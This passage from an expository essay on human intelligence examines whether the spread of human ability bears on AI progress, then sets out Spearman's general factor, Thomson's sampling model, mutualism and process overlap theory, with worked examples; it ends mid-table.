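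Alexander solves this by supposing that the intact human design is far ahead of any other animal's. Damage can then make a person much worse than Einstein and still leave them well ahead of a chimpanzee, just as an airliner that loses an engine is slower than other airliners but still much faster than a bicycle. People could therefore have similar brains and still differ widely in ability, though this doesn't show that the human range is wide. His objection identifies a limit of Grace's argument. The argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a slow crossing.

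### Very specific talents

Random damage often makes an organism worse at many things at once. Houle and his colleagues let fruit flies with nearly identical genes accumulate mutations for 44 generations, with natural selection suspended. They measured six traits related to fitness, such as lifespan and the number of eggs that females laid early and late in life. All 15 correlations between pairs of traits were positive, ranging from 0.45 to 0.88.

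People, however, often have very uneven abilities. Someone may be good at programming and bad at mathematics, or draw badly despite having a vivid visual imagination and nimble fingers. Defects seem unlikely to produce such specific differences. A defect that slows all nerve signals should lower every ability, and a defect in one region of the brain should lower a broad group of them. Programming has existed for only a few generations, so the brain is unlikely to have a part devoted to it that a mutation could damage or spare. And if people carry many small defects, one might expect them to be spread evenly over the brain, leaving each person about equally good at everything.

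The point about even spreading is mistaken. If each of ten skills depends on its own set of genes, and defects occur at random across all of those genes, one person's ten skills will vary as much as different people's scores on a single skill. More defects increase both kinds of variation equally, so they don't make anyone's abilities more even compared with the differences between people.

Real abilities overlap only partly. *Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) reports that scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.3 on average. At that correlation, if both tests use the IQ scale, about a third of people will have two scores that differ by more than 18 points, although some of this is measurement error. The genetic influences on different tests overlap more, with correlations typically above 0.6, where 1 would mean complete overlap. Most genetic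 effects are therefore general, but some could be specific to particular abilities.

Plomin and Deary think that small differences can also grow, because children choose and shape their surroundings to suit their genetic tendencies. They propose this to explain why the heritability of intelligence rises with age, but it could help explain talents too. A child who finds algebra slightly harder than her classmates, and programming slightly easier, may spend her free time programming. After ten years the gap in skill will be large, even though no gene is specific to programming.

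This reply works less well for people who learn one particular skill slowly from their first lesson, before they have had time to choose anything. Broad defects may combine in ways that happen to affect that skill more than others, but it is unclear which differences in the brain would do this. If the cause is not damage but something else, such as brains that suit different kinds of learning, the broken parts explanation is incomplete. That would not refute Grace, because her argument doesn't require damage to explain every difference between people.

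### Uninformative variation and damaged brains

Grace argues that we can learn little from the spread in intelligence about how hard intelligence is to improve. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the spread comes mostly from damage, which Barnett comes close to making when he writes about learning ability.

The first claim requires only that damage could plausibly have produced a wide spread, as judged by someone who hasn't yet looked into the causes. It can hold even if the second claim is false. Similarly, if a sprinkler waters a lawn on most nights, a wet lawn in the morning is poor evidence of rain, even on a morning when rain made it wet.

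There are good prior reasons to take damage seriously. Plomin and Deary suggest that many different mutations and injuries can disrupt the development of intelligence, while high intelligence "requires that everything works right". Houle estimates that mutation accounts for at least about 20% of the genetic variance in fruit flies, and possibly far more. He also allows for other causes, such as coevolution with disease, which keeps several variants of a gene in circulation.

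It is more doubtful that damage is the main cause of the differences among people. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) found signs that rare variants lower intelligence more often than they raise it, but *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014) found no link between cognitive ability and how many such variants people carry. Lars Penke earlier argued that mutation-selection balance maintains the genetic differences in intelligence. *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* (Penke and Jokela, 2016) suggests instead that evolution may have buffered intelligence against mutations, so that most of them have little effect within the normal range.

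Evidence of this kind can also weaken the first claim. Someone who learns that the sprinkler was off last night should treat the wet lawn as much stronger evidence of rain. Similarly, if geneticists showed that harmful mutations could produce only a narrow spread, the forecaster would have to lower her figure of 0.9, and the wide spread could be stronger evidence than before. How much stronger would depend on other causes, such as differences in practice, schooling or childhood illness, which could also produce a wide spread whether intelligence is easy or hard to improve.

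## The case for a single general factor

According to the common cause model, people vary in one real attribute, *g*, which affects how they do on every cognitive test and so makes scores on different tests correlate. Broken parts, by contrast, could make people differ in many unrelated ways. The idea of a common cause goes back to 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's academic ability with how finely they could tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights.

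### Spearman's correction for error

Spearman individually tested the 24 oldest pupils at a village school in Berkshire and found that rankings of their intelligence correlated with their sensory test results at an average of only 0.38. He suspected that measurement errors were hiding a closer relationship, and he used a shooting target to check a formula for correcting for them.

A man and a woman shot at the same series of numbered bands. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52, because neither was a perfect shot. When each of them repeated the series, the man's sets of hits correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Spearman's formula divides the first correlation by the square root of the product of the other two:

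0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) ≈ 1.0

This is the right answer, since both had aimed at the same bands. In the village school, the intelligence rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so the formula gives:

0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

A true correlation can't be above 1, so the estimate is imprecise, as expected with 24 children. Spearman averaged it with estimates from a second method and concluded that whatever the intelligence rankings had in common was exactly what the sensory tests had in common. He called it a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which allowed for more than one cause, and he declined to discuss what it was.

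### The one-factor model

Psychologists write the simplest form of factor analysis, which goes back to Spearman, as an equation for each test:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

Here *g* and the scores each have an average of 0 and an SD of 1. A test's specific part covers luck and any skills that only that test requires. It doesn't correlate with *g* or with the specific part of any other test.

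With scores on this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average product of people's scores on them. If the loadings are *a* and *b*, and the specific parts are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the product for one person is:

(*a* × *g* + *s*₁) × (*b* × *g* + *s*₂) = *ab* × *g*² + *a* × *g* × *s*₂ + *b* × *g* × *s*₁ + *s*₁ × *s*₂

The average of *g*² is the variance of *g*, which is 1. The last three terms average zero because the variables multiplied in each are uncorrelated. That leaves *ab*, so the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

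This has a consequence that real scores could contradict. Any third test should correlate more strongly with classics than with mathematics by the same ratio, namely the loading of classics divided by the loading of mathematics. Spearman published correlations from a preparatory school that allow a check:

| Measure | Correlation with classics | Correlation with mathematics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
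| French | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.47 |

Three of the ratios are nearly identical. The fourth would match them if the 0.45 were 0.53, and chance could easily explain that difference because the figures for telling notes apart come from only 22 boys. Chance could also have made the other three ratios more alike than they would be in a larger sample.

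### How much of the variance *g* accounts for

Suppose ten tests each have a loading of 0.71 on *g*. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, and *g* accounts for about half the variance of each test.

Many researchers use a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. In this example, that total is the plain sum of the ten scores. It captures (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55% of the variance, slightly more than *g* does, because it includes a little of each test's specific part. The sum is still a good measure of *g*, correlating with it at 0.95, compared with 0.71 for a single test, because the specific parts largely cancel out when the scores are added.

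The choice of method can matter more when the correlations are lower. de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, analysed seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first component captured 35.8% of the variance, but a single factor captured only 26.5%. They give a range of 25% to 50% for earlier studies, lower than the usual 40% to 60%, and note that the share depends on the tests and on who takes them.

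The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that the statistical method was bound to produce a general factor. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, reply that this is incorrect. The method always produces a first component, but if the ten tests in the example were unrelated, that component would capture only 10% of the variance.

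### General, broad and narrow abilities

Spearman noticed an exception to his own model when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones at the preparatory school. If a single common factor explained everything the exercises shared, then after correction for error, what the Latin exercises had in common would have correlated at 1 with what the French exercises had in common. The correlation was 0.86, so similar tests evidently share something beyond *g*.

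The American psychologist John Carroll gave this a systematic form in 1993, after re-analysing the correlations from more than 400 studies. According to Deary and colleagues, he found positive correlations and a general component of around 40% or more in all of them, including those by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. His model has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning or speed, are in the middle, and *g* is at the top because people who are good in one broad area tend to be good in the others.

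A test's loading on *g* is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, found that in one set of tests memory loaded 0.50 on *g* and numerical reasoning 0.98. Suppose each test loads 0.8 on its own broad ability. Two memory tests would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but a memory test and a numerical test would correlate at only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.31. In this example, *g* accounts for 16% of the variance in a memory test and about 61% in a numerical one.

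Researchers agree more about the top of the hierarchy than about the middle, and *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes agreeing on a common list of broad abilities as a major challenge for the field. One reason is that the list depends on which tests people take. The set of tests that produced the loadings above had only one clearly spatial test, so no spatial ability emerged, and that test ended up in a group with tests of mechanical knowledge and finding hidden figures.

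### Whether different tests find the same *g*

The psychologist John Horn argued that if *g* changed with the choice of tests, it would be an arbitrary mixture. Earlier researchers tried to answer him by calculating *g* in several ways from the same tests and showing that the results correlated at 0.93 or more. Johnson and colleagues point out that this proves little, because any two positively weighted totals of the same correlated tests will correlate almost perfectly.

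*Just one g* (2004) compared three sets of tests, 42 tests in all, taken by the same 436 adults. Different psychologists had designed the sets with different ideas of what intelligence includes. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. The three *g* factors, each extracted from one set, had pairwise correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the result with five sets of tests.

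This is the strongest evidence that *g* isn't an accident of test design. The correlations are between factors, which leave out each test's specific part and error, so people's actual totals would correlate less strongly. In the ten-test example, totals from two different sets of ten tests would correlate at 0.91. The three sets also shared some kinds of content, including a vocabulary test in each, though the format or the words differed. But if Horn's objection were right, *g* would have changed noticeably from one set to another, and it didn't.

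The result does not show that *g* has a single cause. Every broad set of tests would also produce the same factor if many separate processes affected test scores and each set drew on most of them. The result also does not mean that the other abilities are unimportant. Johnson and colleagues estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise, because tests can measure much of it reliably.

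### School, work and genes

Cognitive test scores predict outcomes in school, work and health. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence at about age 11 and national exam results at 16. Scores also correlate moderately with job performance, and somewhat more strongly in complex jobs. People who score one standard deviation higher in youth have a 20% to 25% lower risk of various illnesses and of death over the following decades.

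These links show that the tests measure something important, but they are weaker evidence about what it is. Schooling seems to depend on intelligence and also to raise it a little. Exams require reading, memory and reasoning, as the tests do, so exam results could correlate with the total score because both depend on many of the same separate skills.

Genetic evidence can also show whether the same DNA differences are associated with several abilities. In the UK Biobank data, de la Fuente and colleagues found that one genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in the seven tests, and that 30 places in the genome were associated with this factor. A common cause would produce such a pattern, but they acknowledge that the findings can't establish why the tests correlate.

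A sharper test uses the reasoning behind the ratios in Spearman's table. If genes link education to the seven tests only through *g*, education's genetic correlation with each test should be proportional to that test's loading. De la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob (2025) checked this for 20 traits in *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors*. Fifteen traits had a genetic correlation with *g*, and for ten of them any departures from proportionality were too small to meet the study's threshold. Education was one of the five exceptions. Its genetic links with two reasoning tests were much stronger than expected, and allowing for them lowered its genetic correlation with *g* from 0.44 to 0.29.

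Some of what looks like the influence of *g* therefore comes from narrower abilities. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about psychiatric disorders, whose genetic correlations with reaction time, reasoning and acquired knowledge differ in size and even direction. These findings are compatible with Carroll's hierarchy, but they are evidence against the idea that genes affect thinking only through *g*.

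### What *g* might be

Spearman later suggested that *g* was a kind of mental energy. More recent proposals are easier to measure.

Jensen favoured mental speed as the explanation for *g*. People with higher test scores tend to react faster, and they need less time to judge a briefly displayed image. But in UK Biobank, the general genetic factor accounted for only 9% of the genetic variance in reaction time, compared with 95% in a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as quickly as possible. Both tests measure speed, so the second is probably more closely related to *g* because people also have to keep track of two sequences at once.

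Working memory is a natural candidate for explaining the general factor, since keeping track of two sequences requires it. In 1990, Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal reported correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning, though later estimates were often much lower. Vocabulary is harder to explain this way, because recalling what a word means puts little strain on working memory. Yet Johnson and colleagues found loadings above 0.8 on *g* for all three of their vocabulary tests, compared with 0.52 and 0.54 for repeating strings of digits. People with better working memory may, however, have learned more words in the first place.

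**Brain efficiency.** In 1988, Haier and colleagues scanned the brains of eight men as they solved abstract puzzles. The brains of those who did better used less glucose, as if they were working less hard. Researchers have since looked for efficiency in how brain regions connect. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* compared such measures with *g* in four separate samples and found no association that held up across them.

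**A fronto-parietal network.** In 2007, Rex Jung and Haier reviewed brain-imaging studies and proposed that intelligence depends on a network linking the frontal and parietal lobes. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* provides some indirect support by showing that the genetic overlap between *g* and brain structure varies across the cortex. But the proposal specifies where the network is without settling which of its properties would be *g*. People might differ in its size, wiring or chemistry.

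Each proposed cause of *g* is somewhat linked to test scores, but Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* that none correlates perfectly with *g* or fully explains why scores on different tests correlate. In their own study, they gave 228 young adults tasks that measured sustained attention, selective attention and the speed of simple decisions. The three measures explained overlapping parts of *g*, and none explained a distinct part of the correlations between tests. This fits a single underlying cause better than several independent ones, but it doesn't identify the cause, and studies of other processes might find a different pattern.

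The general factor, *g*, may not have a single cause. *On the Nature of G* (2015) reproduces a passage from *The g Factor* in which Jensen, the most committed defender of *g*, imagines that every test requiring process A also requires process B. Factor analysis would then always show one factor, even though two processes produce it. Jensen thought it highly probable that *g* is a single thing in test scores but "not unitary at a biological level".

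### A cause or a summary

Psychologists call a factor reflective if it causes the scores, as a room's temperature causes thermometer readings, and formative if it only summarises them, as a price index summarises prices. Warming the room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, whereas a change in the price of bread moves the index but not the price of shoes.

The same goes for test scores. If *g* is a cause, a treatment that raised it by one SD would raise scores on all ten tests in the earlier example by 0.71 SD. If *g* is a summary, the only way to raise it is to raise the abilities it summarises. Under either reading, a child who memorises a list of words will get a higher total score, but there is no reason to expect her to get better at puzzles.

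A table of correlations from a single occasion contains no such changes, so a good fit to the one-factor model can't show that *g* is a cause. Crooked Timber's *Missing the g-spot* (2007) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who compares inferring a cause from the fit to reading the time from a stopped watch. The watch may be right, but it provides no evidence of the time. Shalizi accepts that a single cause might exist, although he thinks it fits poorly with what is known about the brain.

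Many researchers reply that *g* is useful whatever it turns out to be. People were using reliable thermometers more than a century before physicists agreed that heat is the motion of molecules. Likewise, a school can use a total score to find pupils who are likely to struggle, and an employer can use one to predict who will learn a job quickly. Van der Maas and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it leaves the correlations unexplained after a century of research.

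The reply works for prediction, as long as the people and circumstances stay much the same. It doesn't help someone who wants to improve performance, because that person has to know whether there is one quantity to increase or many. It also doesn't show that *g* can be adjusted, since *g* would have to be a cause, and other explanations for why tests correlate can fit the same scores.

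## The case for many separate processes

A general factor can appear in test scores even if nobody has a general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument with dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916). Suppose two scores are each the total of ten dice, and five of the dice count towards both. Each die lands independently of the others, but over many throws the totals will correlate at 0.5 because they share half their dice.

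### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson compared the dice to what he called bonds, very simple elements of the mind or brain, some inherited and some learned. He left open what they were, but they can be thought of as small mental processes. In the simplest version of his sampling model, people differ in each process independently of the others. Each test draws on only some of the processes, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those processes.

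Suppose there are N processes, each with a variance of 1, and each test draws on each process with probability p. A typical test then draws on pN processes, so its variance is pN. Two tests have about p × p × N processes in common. Only these make the two scores rise and fall together, so the average product of people's distances from the two averages is p²N. The product of the two standard deviations is √(pN) × √(pN), or pN, which gives:

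correlation = p²N / pN = p

If p is 0.5 and there are ten tests, all 45 correlations between them are about 0.5. The number of processes affects only how close they are to 0.5. With 1,000 processes, most of the correlations would fall between 0.46 and 0.54, and with 100,000, between 0.496 and 0.504.

Tests can also differ in how many of the processes they draw on. If one test draws on a fraction p₁ of the processes and another on p₂, they correlate at √(p₁ × p₂). Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, gives an example with 108 bonds and four tests that draw on 90, 72, 54 and 36 of them. The first two tests will most probably share 60 bonds, so their correlation is 60 / √(90 × 72), or 0.745. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.913 and 0.816 gives the same figure. The squares of those loadings, five-sixths and four-sixths, are also the fractions of the 108 bonds that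 the two tests draw on. Thomson interprets a squared loading as the share of the mind that the test draws on, whereas Spearman would interpret it as the share of the test's variance due to *g*.

Sampling also reproduces the constant ratios that Spearman found in his school data. A single factor makes certain products of correlations equal, and Thomson checked how closely sampling does the same. He imagined a mind with six bonds and four tests that needed five, four, three and two of them, and worked out every way the tests could overlap. The difference between two such products averaged zero, with an SD of 0.20. With twelve bonds there were 1,078,110 cases, and the SD fell to about 0.13. The variance keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1 / (N − 1), where N is the number of bonds, so with 10,000 bonds the SD would be below 0.005. Thomson concluded that when a few factors reproduce a table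 of correlations, it is a sign that the mind has "hardly any structure".

In the one-factor model of the ten-test example, half of each test's variance is specific to that test. In the sampling model, nearly all of that half comes from processes the test shares with some of the others, because the chance that none of the other nine tests draws on a given process is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%.

Thomson's model had few followers until Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). A sequel, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes Thomson's model as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's but radically different as an account of how the brain works.

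### Objections to sampling

Spearman objected that the model required each test to draw on too much of the mind. Two well-known intelligence tests correlated at about 0.75, so each would have to draw on about three-quarters of all the bonds. Thomson replied that similar tests may sample the same region of the mind, which he called a sub-pool. They could then share most of that region's bonds while using only a small part of the mind.

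Spearman also objected that with very many bonds, everyone would come out nearly equal. If people had a 50% chance of having each of 10,000 bonds, they would have 5,000 on average, with an SD of only 50, or 1% of the average. Thomson answered that heredity and education give some people more bonds than others. But if some people have more bonds of every kind, the bonds are no longer independent, and the total number of bonds a person has is hard to distinguish from general ability. A better answer would have been that correlations do not depend on how large the differences are, and that IQ scoring rescales the differences to an SD of 15 anyway. The 1% would be a problem only if it did not match the size of the differences on tasks that have their own units.

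The London psychologist Hans Eysenck accepted that correlations could not settle the dispute. In *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"* (Eysenck, 1987), he looked instead at which tests have high loadings on *g*. If Thomson was right, these should be the complex tests, because they draw on more bonds. But in data from tests for American aircrew, a test of how quickly people responded to simple signals had an average loading of 0.58, higher than reading comprehension or arithmetic reasoning. On the simple sampling model, the signal test would have to draw on about a third of the mind (0.58² = 0.34). Eysenck considered this result fairly decisive. Arthur Jensen made the same objection about narrow tests in general.

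The result is a problem for Thomson, but a less decisive one than Eysenck thought. Eysenck himself reports that among eight reaction-time tests, those with slower average times correlated more strongly with IQ, as one would expect if complexity matters. Reaction time was also only weakly linked to the general genetic factor in the UK Biobank data. And responding quickly to a signal may be less simple than it seems, since people have to stay alert, tell the signals apart and choose the right response. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind these objections is robust.

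Jensen also objected that some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards, which look very similar, often correlate only modestly. This objection is weak, because two tests can look alike without drawing on the same processes. He also argued that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. If each test drew on a random half of all processes, destroying a tenth of the processes would lower every score by about a tenth. So specific impairments are evidence against purely random sampling, though they are compatible with sampling from sub-pools.

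Sub-pools make the model more realistic, but they also make it harder to refute, since a researcher can propose a new one for each result that doesn't fit. According to Tredoux (2025), Jensen considered Thomson's theory too vague to test directly. Tredoux himself thinks it merely assumes *g* in the form of "a gaggle of little *g*s", because each bond can contribute to any test and is therefore already a small general ability.

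Tredoux is right that chance alone does not produce the correlations. The processes have to be useful in many different tests. This is a substantial assumption about the mind, but a weaker one than assuming a general ability. In Thomson's model, someone who is strong in one process is no more likely to be strong in another, and improving one process helps only with the tests that use it.

### Abilities that help one another grow

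In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities correlate because they helped one another grow, so the tests need not have any processes in common. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean.

The equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from one another. Each ability has a level xᵢ, which grows at this rate:

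rate of change of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ × (1 − xᵢ / Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ × (sum of Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ) / Kᵢ

The first term is the ability's growth on its own. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and surroundings, and aᵢ determines how fast it gets there. The second term is the growth added by the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The model uses the same values of M for everyone, so people end up at different levels only because their limits differ.

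Growth stops when the rate of change is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then leaves Kᵢ − xᵢ + (sum of Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ) = 0. If every ability helps every other to the same degree c, the resting state is:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + c × (sum of the other x)

Suppose there are ten abilities, c is 0.075, and the ten limits all have a variance of 1 and do not correlate with one another. A child with a high limit for vocabulary is then no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for puzzles. Adding up the ten equations shows that the sum of all the levels is the sum of all the limits divided by 1 − 9c, or 0.325. Putting this back into the equation for a single ability gives:

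xᵢ = 0.93 × Kᵢ + 0.215 × (sum of all ten K)

The last term is the same for all ten abilities, so it makes them correlate. Each ability has a variance of 1.73 and any two have a covariance of 0.86, so their correlation is 0.86 / 1.73, or about 0.5.

Here c is close to the largest value that works, because at 1/9 or above the abilities would push one another up without end. But van der Maas and colleagues report that a positive manifold still appears when the links are sparse and weak, with a few even harmful. This result matters because training in one skill often does little for others.

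The psychologist Gilles Gignac argues that if mutual help produced the correlations, they should be weak in young children and strengthen as the children grow. He reports instead that the general factor is stable from the age of three. A defender can reply that the resting state does not depend on the growth rates aᵢ, so the model does not fix the age at which the correlations reach full strength. But this reply makes the model's predictions less definite. Following the same children for several years would test the model more directly.

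Gignac also thinks the links are very unlikely to happen to form a pattern that a single factor could explain. He expected the links to leave extra correlations between particular pairs of tests, but found none in several data sets. Van der Maas and his colleague Kees-Jan Kan replied that Gignac's premise is wrong, because equal links produce exactly the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings.

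This answers the claim that mutualism must leave extra correlations, but Gignac has a point about uneven links. If two of the ten abilities in the example did not help each other directly, their correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.36. A study of a few hundred people could probably detect that difference. But a single factor rarely explains a large set of tests perfectly. Similar tests usually share something beyond *g*, as Spearman's Latin and French exercises did, and stronger links between similar abilities would also produce this overlap.

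### Three mechanisms, one table of correlations

The sampling and mutualism examples give the same result as the earlier one-factor example, in which ten tests each had a loading of 0.71 on *g*:

| Model | What people differ in | Setting | Correlation between any two tests | Effect of improving one of these things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | *g* and ten specific parts | Loadings of 0.71 | 0.50 | Improving *g* raises all ten scores; improving a specific part raises one |
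| Sampling | Thousands of separate processes | p = 0.5 | 0.50 | About five of the ten scores rise very slightly |
| Mutualism | Ten separate limits | c = 0.075 | 0.50 | One ability rises most, and the other nine rise by about a fifth as much |

Factor analysis of any of these three sets of scores would produce one general factor, with the same loadings and the same share of the variance. The factor corresponds to a real attribute of each person in the first case, but only summarises many separate attributes in the other two. The table of correlations therefore can't show which case describes real people.

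The agreement does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. If the correlations had all been 0.3, loadings of 0.55, a p of 0.3 or a c of about 0.06 would each have reproduced them.

### Executive processes as bottlenecks

Thomson never said what his bonds were, and his basic model does not explain why verbal tests correlate more strongly with one another than with spatial ones. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to fix both problems with process overlap theory, which they published in 2016 and describe with colleagues in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

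In this theory, answering a test question requires several processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial processes. Others are executive processes, which control attention in many kinds of task. They include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding back a habitual response. No single process is necessary for every question, so the theory does not include a general ability.

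Executive processes matter so much because strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. In the theory, a person's total for a domain, s, is the sum of how far each of their processes is above or below what the question demands, weighted by how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. The chance of meeting that domain's demands is eˢ / (1 + eˢ), and the chance of a correct answer is the product of these chances across the domains.

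Suppose a puzzle requires two spatial processes and some executive ones, all with a weight of 1. A woman is 2 units above the demand on one spatial process and 1 unit below it on the other. Her spatial total is 1, which gives her a 73% chance of meeting the spatial demands, so her stronger spatial process makes up for the weaker one. Her executive total is −2, which gives her a 12% chance of meeting the executive demands. Her chance of solving the puzzle is 0.73 × 0.12, or about 9%. Perfect spatial processes would raise this only to 12%, while an executive total of 1 would raise it to 53%.

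Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on many different tests, which makes the tests correlate. Two verbal tests correlate more strongly because they also share verbal processes. The theory can thus account for broad abilities with a general factor above them. It also explains why *g* is so closely related to working memory, which depends on the control of attention.

The theory's main gap is that nobody has settled which executive processes exist or how they relate to one another. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the original theory treated the executive system as a black box. The gap is serious because if the executive processes correlated almost perfectly, they would amount to a general ability under another name.

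Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, suspect that executive functions and working memory are close to redescriptions of *g*, because researchers measure them with the same kinds of test that produce *g*. They prefer a comparison, based on the psychologist Mike Anderson's theory, to a faulty cassette player that spoils every tape. The player represents a single mechanism, whereas Kovacs and Conway's explanation requires several.

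Deary and colleagues also tested two of the theory's claims on older Scottish adults, all born in 1936. Kovacs and Conway had predicted that ageing of the front of the brain would affect how strongly tests correlate. Deary and colleagues took this to mean that tests would correlate more strongly in people whose frontal lobes had shrunk more. Among 681 people, the general factor accounted for about 53% of the variance in those with the most shrinkage and 29% in those with the least, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Kovacs and Conway had also written that fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is tied to particular brain regions, whereas *g* is not. In the Scottish data, fluid reasoning and *g* were related to the size of the same regions, to almost exactly the same degree. This counts against one of the theory's supporting claims, but it doesn't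 show that the executive processes are a single process.

### What equivalence proves

Two models are statistically equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. The three examples above are equivalent only in their correlations, and test scores contain other information. Some network models and latent variable models are equivalent in more than their correlations. In a network model, the answers or abilities affect one another directly, while in a latent variable model, an unobserved quantity such as *g* affects them all. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for questions with right or wrong answers, certain network models give every pattern of answers exactly the same probability as certain latent variable models do.

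A test with three questions is enough to show how this works. In the network version, getting one question right makes a person more likely to get the others right. The model, which physicists first used for magnets, gives each pattern of answers a weight that depends on how many pairs of answers agree:

weight = e^(0.5 × (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree))

If the three answers are all right or all wrong, all three pairs agree and the weight is e^1.5, or 4.48. In each of the six mixed patterns, one pair agrees and two disagree, so the weight is e^−0.5, or 0.61. The eight weights add up to 12.6. Dividing each weight by this total gives a probability of 35.6% for three right answers, 35.6% for three wrong ones, and 4.8% for each mixed pattern.

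Now suppose the questions have no effect on one another, but half the population is strong and half is weak. Strong people get each question right with probability 0.892, and weak people with probability 0.108. The chance that a random person gets all three right is (0.892³ + 0.108³) / 2, or 35.6%, the same as when the questions were linked. The probabilities of the other seven patterns of right and wrong answers also match. However many people took this test, their answers could not show whether the questions were linked or the people were of two kinds.

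Despite this result, some networks and latent variable models make different predictions. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom point out in *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) that if a common factor produced the scores, any two tests would generally remain correlated even among people with identical scores on all the others. A network model predicts no such correlation between tests that have no direct link. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that the sampling model may also differ from factor models in ways that correlations do not show. Researchers can therefore test these theories against each other if they specify details that the basic versions leave open.

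When two models predict the same data, the data cannot change how likely one is compared with the other. By Bayes' rule, a psychologist who thought a common cause four times as likely as sampling before seeing the ten-test table should still think so afterwards, and so should a colleague who thought the reverse. If the models are equivalent, these correlations cannot show which mechanism produced them, but that does not make the mechanisms equally plausible. Even Thomson, after decades of arguing that the correlations did not require *g*, wrote in his obituary of Spearman that there was "probably" a general factor of intelligence.

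Anyone who favours one mechanism therefore needs reasons from outside the table, and each mechanism has a weakness. A common cause is the simplest explanation, but researchers have not identified one in a century of work. Sampling requires very different tests to share many processes. Mutualism requires abilities to help one another during childhood more than training studies suggest.

The mechanisms could also operate together. Van der Maas and colleagues think some sampling is inevitable, because probably no test can be designed to measure only one process. They also find it implausible that growing abilities never help one another, and they expect some abilities, such as working memory, to have more influence than others.

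Deary and colleagues suggest another combination, in which many unrelated features of the brain contribute to *g*, and *g* affects every test. In their Scottish sample, the volume inside the skull and a score based on DNA differences associated with education were unrelated to each other, but both were linked to *g*. If they are right, *g* has no single source in the brain, but improving any one of these features would raise performance on every kind of test.

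## What evidence could tell the models apart

The common cause, sampling and mutualism models can produce the same table of correlations, but they make different predictions about what happens when an ability changes. Some researchers test these predictions by following the same children for years. Others have begun to study AI models, whose makers know things about them that nobody knows about people, such as each model's exact size.

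### Differences between children and changes within a child

Psychologists often infer how a person changes over time from how people differ from each other, which would give the wrong answer in the earlier example of coffee and neuroticism. This inference assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that the averages, spreads and correlations across many people at one moment match those of a single person over a long time. Coin tossing is ergodic because a thousand people who each toss a coin once get about the same share of heads as one person who tosses it a thousand times.

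Ergodicity requires that everyone follow the same rules, and that the rules and the averages stay constant over time. Children's averages rise as they grow, so strict ergodicity fails. It is more useful to ask how much of the pattern across children also appears within each child.

*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of this question in Greek-speaking children. The tests covered attention, working memory, several kinds of reasoning and, in most of the studies, children's awareness of their own thinking.

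| Children | Age at the start | Rounds of testing | Correlation of *g* with *g* at a later round | Correlation of *g* with later relative change |
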